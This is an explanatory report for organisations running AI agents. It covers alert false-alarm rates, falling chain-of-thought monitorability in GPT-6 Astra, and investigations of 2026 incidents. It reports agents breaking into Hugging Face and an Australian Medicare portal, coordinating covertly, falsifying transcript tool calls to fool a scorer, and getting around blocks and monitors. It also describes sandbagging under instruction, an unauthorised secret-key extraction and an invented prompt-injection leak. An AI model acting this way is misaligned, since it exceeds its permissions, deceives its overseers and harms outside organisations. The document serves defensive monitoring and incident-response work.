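With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 2,000 actions is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86%, assuming the alarms are independent. If each alarm pauses the run until somebody responds, a deployer that leaves agents working overnight on runs of this length will find most of them paused in the morning.

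Checking 40 times instead of 2,000, with the same error rate per check, would stop only about 4% of harmless runs. The deployer then has to place the checks before actions that matter, because an agent can do a lot of damage in the 50 steps between them. The error rate per check must still be low. Hossain and colleagues' monitor raised 5 false alerts in 120 harmless checks, and at that rate 40 checks would interrupt about 82% of harmless runs.

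Anthropic instead makes each false alarm less disruptive. Its classifier wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless tool calls, or eight in a run of 2,000. The agent usually finds another method, so the user may never hear about them. A fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Having a slower check reconsider whatever the filter flags reduced that to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of real oversteps missed from 6.6% to 17%.

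When bad runs are rare, whoever answers the alerts faces a further problem. Suppose an organisation runs agents 10,000 times and 10 of the runs are bad. Its monitor detects 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

| | Bad runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

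Only 9 of the 109 alerts, about 8%, are real. If each alert takes 15 minutes to investigate, the team spends about 27 hours to find nine bad runs and misses one. Investigators who find nothing wrong eleven times out of twelve may start to dismiss alerts by habit, as users do with prompts. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

If *SafetyDrift*'s published rates held for whole runs at the same organisation, it would flag nearly 1,200 good runs along with nine or ten bad ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. It might still be useful as a lightweight filter for selecting which runs a reviewing model should read.

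### OpenAI's replay test and its own coding agents

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before and missed only low-severity ones. OpenAI then restored limited access, and as of 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

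This evidence is encouraging but weak. OpenAI didn't publish the number of replays or a detection rate, and no outside body checked the result. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doesn't always misbehave in the same way when a situation is repeated, so a replay without incident may be partly due to luck. OpenAI had also used failures from internal deployment to develop its new evaluations, so the test provides little evidence about kinds of failure it hadn't already seen.

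There is also some reason to doubt the severity ratings. In one of the "low-severity" misses, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. A deployer would do better to rate such actions by what would have happened if they had worked.

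OpenAI's July post doesn't give a false-alarm rate either. It says the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative and that the company has since tuned them to interrupt users less.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the abilities, behaviour and safeguards of the model it released in September, gives more detailed figures on the company's monitoring. OpenAI took 54,218 earlier tasks from its staff's use of Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had GPT-6 Astra produce a new ending while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then rated misbehaviour in each ending from 0 to 4.

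Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one such case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking permission, Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. This resembles the search for a key at PocketOS.

The monitor rated 13.6% of Astra's endings at severity 1 or 2, often for minor faults such as overstated confidence. It rated only 34 endings, or 0.06%, at 3 or above. If a deployer's agents behaved similarly, pausing at severity 1 or above would stop about one task in seven, while pausing at 3 or above would stop about one in 1,600. A deployer could sensibly log the minor cases for later review and interrupt only for serious ones.

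After the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI extended internal monitoring to all tool use by Astra models, including during training and evaluation. The monitoring system pages staff who can stop the work. Most deployers could not afford to keep staff on call for every agent, but they could do so for the agents with the most access.

### Monitoring without the model's reasoning

Many models work through a problem in writing before they act or answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. Suppliers often withhold the raw text from customers, and sometimes from outside testers. Apollo Research, for example, wanted to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not read Sol's reasoning.

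A deployer that runs its own harness, instead of depending on a supplier's platform for logs, still has the user's request, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's messages. OpenAI's guide recommends combining these with logs from the machine the agent ran on and with access gateway logs, which show what the agent attempted and under whose authority.

An agent's actions alone will often be enough to raise an alarm about deletions, payments and leaks. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the agent's reasoning. But if an agent does a poor security review, its actions may not show whether it made an honest mistake or underperformed on purpose. Its messages can sometimes supply the missing information. The model that disguised its credential told the user what it was doing, so a deployer could have found out without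 access to its reasoning.

Anthropic and OpenAI reached different conclusions about how much a monitor should read. Anthropic's classifier performed worse on cases of overstepping when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only actions. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. Anthropic's classifier decides whether a user authorised an action, which the request and the action usually show. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor often has to work out why a model gave an answer, which the answer alone may not reveal. A deployer could use an action-based check to block actions and a fuller review for investigations.

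*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) studies how to predict, during a run, that a web-browsing agent will fail. It uses only the agent's observable behaviour, as deployers must.

### Less revealing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a substantial decrease in how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning. To measure this, OpenAI sets Astra a task and then questions another model, called the monitor, about Astra's behaviour. For instance, OpenAI may give Astra a hint and ask the monitor whether the hint changed Astra's answer. The monitor reads Astra's reasoning, its actions or both. Its score depends on how many real cases it identifies and how many others it correctly clears, so it gains nothing by flagging everything.

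Monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was long. Monitors that read everything also did worse with Astra. Much of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence, and some was nearly empty. In one set of coding tests, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary reorganisation of code. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

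Monitors that read only actions scored higher for Astra, but a higher score did not always mean that Astra behaved better. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could then deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text, which may limit evasion to tasks that need little reasoning. These tests don't measure how often Astra would try to evade monitors without being told to. Still, OpenAI's chief scientist was "deeply worried" by the trend, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

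OpenAI responds that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break rules. The replayed Codex tasks support this, with 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those tasks by judging the chain of thought, so some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Astra also did better in tests that measured its actions directly.

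OpenAI now monitors all tool use by Astra, in customers' deployments as well as its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this takes significant computing power. The supplier's monitor can use reasoning that the customer may never receive. But it may not have the customer's own rules, such as that only a finance director can approve a contract, unless they are in the text the harness sends. A deployer should therefore ask whether its supplier would report an alert, to whom and how quickly, and still run its own checks on limits that only it knows.

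If monitorability keeps falling at this rate, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its current systems. It is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring, which examines the model's internal computations instead of its written reasoning. This requires access to the running model, so a deployer that uses the model through a supplier's service could not do it independently. The deployer's own monitor would still have to rely on the agent's actions and a record of where the data went.

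## Reconstructing what the agents did in the Hugging Face intrusion

An organisation also relies on records of its agents' actions to investigate a failure. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators found that some of the agents had falsified parts of the records of their actions.

OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards and started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through an internal server that supplied software packages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.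 OpenAI adds in its own technical report that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and copied four private code repositories.

### What each investigation had to work with

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had gained unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models.

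Hugging Face's later timeline draws on more than its own logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the attack came from a sandbox at another company, and that its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from there while stopping the intrusion. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes the result, about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. These logs begin only once the agents were outside OpenAI's network. The timeline also describes a single autonomous agent, whereas METR counted about 700. The agents may have been hard to tell apart because they shared one sandbox.

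OpenAI learned of its part in the attack a week later. On 19 July it detected suspicious activity inside its network, then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. For its report, OpenAI could use its own alerts, the contents of the package server and the agents' transcripts. It traced the problem back to May, when agents in training first left notes for one another on the server.

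Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis.

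| Investigation | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The sequence of actions against its own systems | What happened inside OpenAI's network beforehand, and how many agents took part |
| OpenAI | The earlier incidents, the weaknesses the agents used, and how far they got | Outside confirmation of much of its account, although the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings |
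| METR and Redwood | How the agents coordinated, why they joined the attack, and that some transcripts were false in places | How training produced the behaviour, and what agents did inside OpenAI after 13 July |

METR and Redwood also tested how complete their evidence was. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the tool call that wrote each one. The agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the messages, but most transcripts had small gaps, so the collection held only a little over 90% of the activity. A deployer can run the same check by picking entries from its network logs and looking for the matching tool calls.

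The accounts differ on the agents' goal and the number of exposed credentials. The Decoder's July article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents were trying to steal test solutions. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. It would be hard to tell from a network log which account is right, because an agent with either goal would download many of the same files. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 exposed credentials on 10 July, while METR describes two working ones, so the two figures may count different things.

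At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Even with access to OpenAI's data, METR could not determine why. It suspects that some unidentified outside process ended them. OpenAI had not yet noticed the intrusion, so this was not a response to it. A deployer should therefore log what ended each run as well as what started it.

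### False entries in the transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the transcript showed one command while the runtime ran another. In one case, the recorded command should have returned "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

The agents' reasoning explains why they did this. They had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without doing the work, but they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. In every case METR saw, the stated aim of tampering was to deceive the scoring program, not people.

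All the falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests. It looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but a successful attempt might leave no sign in the transcript. The true share is probably somewhat above 7%, because METR's automated search missed several cases the investigators knew about.

This is not an estimate of how often ordinary business agents falsify their transcripts. The investigators had selected agents that used the message board. OpenAI was testing those agents on hacking tasks with safeguards off, and the agents shared their methods with one another. An invoice agent has much less reason to falsify its transcript, though it might have some if its deployer rewards it for runs that look correct.

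The finding does show that a transcript can be false even when nobody edits it afterwards. A common way to detect later edits is to give each log entry a fingerprint that also depends on the entry before it:

fingerprint(*n*) = H(fingerprint(*n* − 1), entry(*n*))

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, that changes if the text changes. If someone alters entry 40, the fingerprints from 40 onwards no longer match a copy stored elsewhere. Comparing fingerprints would not have exposed the agents' false tool calls, because the entries were already false when the harness wrote them.

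To catch those, a deployer has to compare the transcript with records made outside the agent's reach, such as a log from the machine beneath the sandbox or from the service that received the request. It should also copy those records elsewhere as they are written. When OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, agents had already gained administrator rights over the cluster where the messages were stored. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages, but could not rule it out. In October, METR recommended treating the tools that observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

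The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, which helped the investigators interpret what they were doing.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text that a model processes), so METR and Redwood had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

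The analysis agents made some errors. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other attacking agents had approved the change.

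METR saw no clear case of an analysis agent lying, but doubts it would have noticed one. It believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no team of people could have read the material in six days.

A deployer can use a model to find and sort evidence, then have a person check the original entries behind every claim that matters. A second reading by a different supplier's model would reduce the chance that both models make the same mistakes. If an agent ran for only an hour, its transcript is usually short enough for one person to read in full, and reading it all is safer than relying on a summary.

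ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* reports that leading models would not analyse the commands from the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face had to use other models. METR and Redwood ran into similar blocks until OpenAI gave them a model version without those filters. It would help a deployer to find a model that can analyse attack data before it needs one, and to check that it is allowed to send confidential logs to that model.

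### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. It limited quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context on how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

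Critics objected that a company under investigation should not have this power, and that METR's future access depends on that company's goodwill. They also thought the team was too small and the questions too narrow. Some wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as official air-crash investigators. Others objected to using GPT-5.6 Sol to judge an incident it had taken part in.

METR's report answers some of these points. OpenAI supplied more data whenever the investigators identified gaps, and the causes of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope. METR also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced its editing and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

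The agreement fell well short of what METR had called for the day before it was signed. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data. METR's team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. The team's mandate also excluded investigating how training had led to the behaviour.

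The sequence of events from 11 to 13 July is well supported because Hugging Face and OpenAI held separate records of it. There is much less independent evidence about why the model behaved as it did and whether OpenAI's remedies will work. A business that hires an outside investigator can avoid part of this problem by agreeing beforehand who may edit the report and which systems the investigator may inspect.

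### What to record

Missing details slowed the investigation. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. METR and Redwood had to estimate them, and checked their method against 20 exact times. They also thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a project stage until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name.

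For a business agent, the record of each action should include the following.

| What to record | Invented example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the task | Clerk 31, task 5531 | Whose authority the agent was using |
| The agent's identity | Invoice agent 4.1, exact model version, sandbox 19 | Which software acted, and whether other runs share the fault |
| Context and policy | The text sent to the model, and version 12 of the access rules | What instructions and limits applied at that moment |
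| Action and destination | Upload to the accountants' file service, 09:08:14 | What the agent tried to do, and where |
| Approvals | Allowed by rule 7, no person asked | Who or what permitted it, and on what basis |
| Result | File service accepted 6 MB | What actually happened |

Investigators should take the result of each action from the system that carried it out, not from the agent. No single source holds everything a reconstruction needs. The harness records the task, the text the model received and the tool calls it made, so it is the best place to look for the reason behind an action. Endpoint records from the machine where the agent's commands run show what the harness can miss, such as which files a script opened. Gateway records show which requests left the machine and whether the gateway allowed them, but a gateway that passes encrypted traffic without decrypting it may record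 only the destination and the amount of data.

To combine these records, the deployer needs the same task number in all of them and clocks that agree. If the endpoint's clock is two minutes slow, an upload can appear to come after the alert it caused.

### A small incident as a timeline

In this invented case, a wholesaler's agent matches delivery notes to invoices. It is allowed to upload finished reports to a file service that the company shares with its accountants, but its rules forbid sending out suppliers' prices.

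| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Harness | Clerk 31 starts task 5531 |
| 09:06 | Harness | The agent opens delivery note 778, which contains text asking AI agents to share price lists |
| 09:07 | Harness | The agent runs a script to compare totals, with the result "no differences" |
| 09:07 | Endpoint | The script opens 214 supplier price files |
| 09:08 | Gateway | Sandbox 19 uploads 6 MB to a folder that an outsider can open |
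| 09:12 | Harness | The agent tells the clerk that all the notes match |
| 10:05 | Gateway | A routine check raises an alert about the folder |
| 10:09 | Harness | A security officer stops the agent |
| 10:13 | Gateway | Sandbox 19 uploads another 2 MB |
| 10:16 | Gateway | The officer revokes the agent's credential for the file service |
| 10:17 | Gateway | The gateway refuses a third upload |

Someone who read only the agent's summary would conclude that nothing had gone wrong. The full harness record shows the suspicious text in the delivery note, but the script's result looks harmless in it. The endpoint record shows which files the script opened, and the gateway record shows where the data went.

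The records do not prove that the agent falsified its transcript, because the script may have printed "no differences" after reading the price files. The company can settle this by examining the script. In the meantime, it should treat all 214 price files as disclosed, warn the suppliers concerned and find out who sent delivery note 778.

The likely cause is a prompt injection, because the agent opened the price files only after reading the note. The order of events alone does not prove this. The agent's later tool calls, or its reasoning if the company has it, could show whether the agent took the note as an instruction.

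### Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials

The second upload happened because stopping the agent did not stop the script it had started, which kept running with a valid credential for another seven minutes. Revoking only the credential would have left the agent free to look for another one, as the PocketOS agent did.

Both problems appeared in the Hugging Face case. Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, but credentials they had shared with the others continued to work. Some of the remaining agents were still active when Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, and they kept running after that. One of them considered in its reasoning whether it could create a new key.

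A responder therefore has to stop the agent, any other agents it started and every program it left running, and separately revoke each credential the agent held or might have copied. If the agent is uploading or deleting data, cutting off its access at the service may be quicker than finding every process. Responders should practise both steps, because few will know offhand where an agent's programs run or which credentials it can reach.

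The next step is to preserve the evidence. Rebuilding an infected sandbox is a good way to remove harmful code, but it also deletes files and temporary records that might explain the failure. OpenAI got this right on 5 July, when it took a compromised package server offline and kept a copy of its storage before starting a replacement server.

OpenAI's response to the earlier warnings was weaker. On 27 June, a security tool reported that agents were probing the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to send each other messages, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic put the server out of action, and the next day investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they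 had used and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. A day later, agents found another way to send messages and another weakness in the same server.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that its incident-response leaders did not understand how significant the agents' messages were. Its repairs in early July addressed how the agents had got in, but many agents still had tasks they could not complete by permitted means. Before restarting an agent, a deployer should be able to explain both why it tried the forbidden action and why it succeeded.

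Recovery also means checking what the agent changed, restoring damaged data from a copy the agent could not reach, and clearing any harmful text from its memory. In the wholesaler's case, restarting the agent without removing delivery note 778 could cause the same incident again.

### Why rerunning an agent may not repeat the failure

An investigator can replay a recorded run by reading each step and its result, without changing anything. Running the agent again from the same starting point is an experiment, and the agent may well act differently.

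One reason is that models usually choose their words partly at random. If an agent has a 99% chance of making the same choice as before at each of 200 steps, and any difference sends the run in a new direction, the chance of repeating the whole run is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

An agent's surroundings may also change after the run. A website may have new contents, a responder may have revoked the key the agent used, and the supplier may have updated or withdrawn the model. In the Hugging Face case, each agent also depended on messages from hundreds of others, so an investigator would need to recreate all those messages to give one agent the same inputs.

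*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs to reconstruct an incident, including the complete inputs to the model, the same model version and runtime, and settings such as the random seed, a number that fixes some of the random choices. Many deployers cannot obtain all of these from a supplier.

Repeated runs can still give a rough idea of how often a failure occurs. But by the 3/*n* rule, 20 reruns without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 15%, so they are poor evidence that the original record was wrong or that a fix has worked. The reruns should use fake data and have no access to live systems, because reproducing the failure would otherwise repeat the harm.

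### From events to causes

A timeline shows what happened, but the deployer also has to decide what to change. Ezell and colleagues adapt methods that aviation and other industries use to study accidents as chains of causes. They look for three kinds of factor.

System factors are built into the agent, and include its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as an unclear request, excessive access or a web page containing a prompt injection. Cognitive errors are failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" only to describe faults in behaviour, and do not assume that the agent thinks as people do.

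Under their framework, several system factors may have contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI reports that it trained its internal model while agents were already using a message board and reaching the internet through the package server. One of its researchers also told METR that agents had learned to cooperate with other agents in some settings.

The contextual factors included the impossible tasks, the shared server and the exposed Hugging Face credentials. ExploitGym's developers estimate that agents cannot succeed through the intended flaw in about 30% to 40% of its target programs. The agents then misunderstood how the test would score them and decided to join an attack that they recognised in their reasoning as out of bounds.

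Each factor calls for a different remedy, often from a different party. OpenAI could change its training, remove impossible tasks and separate the agents' access to the server. Hugging Face could fix the flaws in its own systems but could not change the model. In the wholesaler's case, the company can block uploads to unknown folders, and its supplier may be able to make the model more resistant to instructions hidden in documents.

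The framework helps investigators list possible causes, but it does not show which mattered most. An investigator with plenty of transcripts but little information about training will naturally find more contextual causes. Reasoning records can help, but Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what led it to act.

They recommend that an incident report identify the exact model and system version, the tools involved and what those tools could do. A deployer should also keep a history of changes to the harness and its instructions. If an agent began leaking files on Tuesday and the history shows that the company installed a new connector on Monday, investigators can start by checking the connector.

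### How long to keep the records

Complete logs can themselves cause harm. They may contain employees' questions, customers' personal data, every confidential document an agent opened and any passwords it came across, so a thief might gain more by stealing the logs than by attacking the agent.

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete records for an initial period, keeping them longer after an incident or for high-risk tasks, and removing sensitive details from any report shared with others. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage rules. Some Anthropic and OpenAI customers can arrange for the supplier to keep none of this data. That protects privacy but may make a full investigation impossible unless the customer has its own logs.

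A thirty-day retention period can be too short. The first message that OpenAI traced on its package server dated from 12 May, 68 days before OpenAI detected the suspicious activity of 19 July. A deployer could keep basic facts about each action, such as the person, agent, destination and result, for a year and delete most of the full text after two or three months. In the wholesaler's case, the basic facts would still show that data had left the company, but not the text in delivery note 778. An alert should therefore automatically stop the full record of that run from being deleted.

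The deployer should limit access to the full text to a few people and log who opens it. It should also tell employees what it records, because an agent's transcript can reveal a lot about how the person using the agent works.

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate automatically for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, so the requirement would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that matches invoices.

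The EU has postponed this duty. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports new start dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 26 applies only to logs under the deployer's control. If a recruitment agent runs on its supplier's platform, the supplier may control many of the relevant logs, and the employer may later be unable to explain why the agent rejected someone. The contract should state which logs the employer can export, how soon, and how long the supplier will keep the rest.

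## The Medicare portal breach: when a supplier's own agents cause the harm

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier agent runs for similar behaviour. By mid-August 2026 it had found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June, a breach the government did not know about.

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, ran the site.

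### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine, as part of an evaluation. The agent ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

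OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had sent instructions through the server's public reporting page and made the server run them, without using an account or password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

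Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, which then found a workaround, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. If so, the agent knowingly crossed a limit, though only its transcript could confirm that.

The known extent of the activity grew over time. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contacts with three other government sites appeared to be normal visits to public information. By a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports the figure and the hearing.

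### How the news reached the government

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff first see the email |
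| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The government makes the breach public and orders a rapid review |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions in parliament |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of the review |

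OpenAI sent its notice 83 days after the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 84, apparently by combining the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email. For about the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then took another 29 days to tell the agency.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed those weeks to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, because a false report would waste the recipient's time. But Services Australia's staff confirmed the reported flaw the day after they started testing it, and they could have done the same in August if OpenAI had told them then. The flawed portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had documented the breach, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Kwon told the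 hearing that OpenAI should have informed the affected parties much sooner, and that it had learned to give notice even with partial information.

OpenAI also had better ways to reach the government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice.

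The government also lost time. Staff checked the inbox only once a day, so the email went unread for a day and a half, and the agency then rated the incident as low impact. Nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

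### Other companies and the reported tens of thousands of incidents

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. It is still reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs and about 50 petabytes of data, so it may well find more incidents. OpenAI says the review uses around 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

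Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May 2026, according to a Ukrainian news report, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* ("OpenAI's AI agent hacked an Australian government website"). The report calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's began a month earlier. The TechRadar columnist's count of disclosed incidents covers four companies, including Meta. About 15 of those incidents affected an outside party, far fewer than the number of organisations OpenAI has notified. Some incidents may have affected several organisations, and OpenAI may have notified others without publishing the details.

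In the Axios article *Scoop*, Mills (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating a much larger number of incidents, in the tens of thousands. An incident here is a case where a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox, hijacking a website or trying to bypass a monitor. The total includes failed attempts and incidents from tests in which the companies deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

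The definition makes the number plausible, but also a poor measure of danger to other organisations. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, where the task was impossible without escaping. A million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents even if every attempt failed. OpenAI's count of 100 or more notices is more useful to an outside organisation because each notice went to a real recipient, although it does not show how many recipients suffered harm.

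### Customers and strangers

Businesses usually assess whether a supplier might lose their data, suffer an outage or deliver a faulty product. Model suppliers bring a further risk because they run capable agents of their own. They run these agents on a very large scale, sometimes with safeguards off, and some have internet access. In the Medicare case, OpenAI both supplied the model and deployed the agent. Under its own rule that whoever deploys an agent answers for the outcome, OpenAI was responsible for the breach.

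A supplier's agents can harm its customers. Mills reports that OpenAI agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users onto the internet. A customer at least has a contract with the supplier that it can use to demand notice and evidence.

The harm can also fall on organisations that have never bought from the supplier. An agent looking for health statistics may visit any site that publishes them. Refusing to do business with OpenAI would not have kept its agent away from the Medicare portal, and no purchasing review would have identified the risk. Organisations that are not customers have to rely on their own defences, the general law and the supplier's willingness to report incidents.

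*Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, Australian government guidance from July 2026, recommends making a named executive accountable for the risks from malicious actors' use of AI and from the organisation's own use of it. A supplier's test agent doesn't fit well into either category, so an organisation that follows the guidance should also make that executive accountable for the risks from agents that others run without malicious intent.

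### Finding an agent in the logs

Agents do not reliably identify themselves to the sites they visit, so a website owner will usually do better to look for suspicious behaviour than to try to tell whether a visitor is a person or a program.

Suppose a statistics portal's log shows 40 refused requests from one source within ten minutes, followed by a successful request for a file that no public page links to. That sequence should trigger an alert, whoever sent the requests. A rule that checks each request separately could miss it. A rule that checks for the whole sequence would still miss an agent that found a way in after one or two refusals, or one that spread its requests over many addresses.

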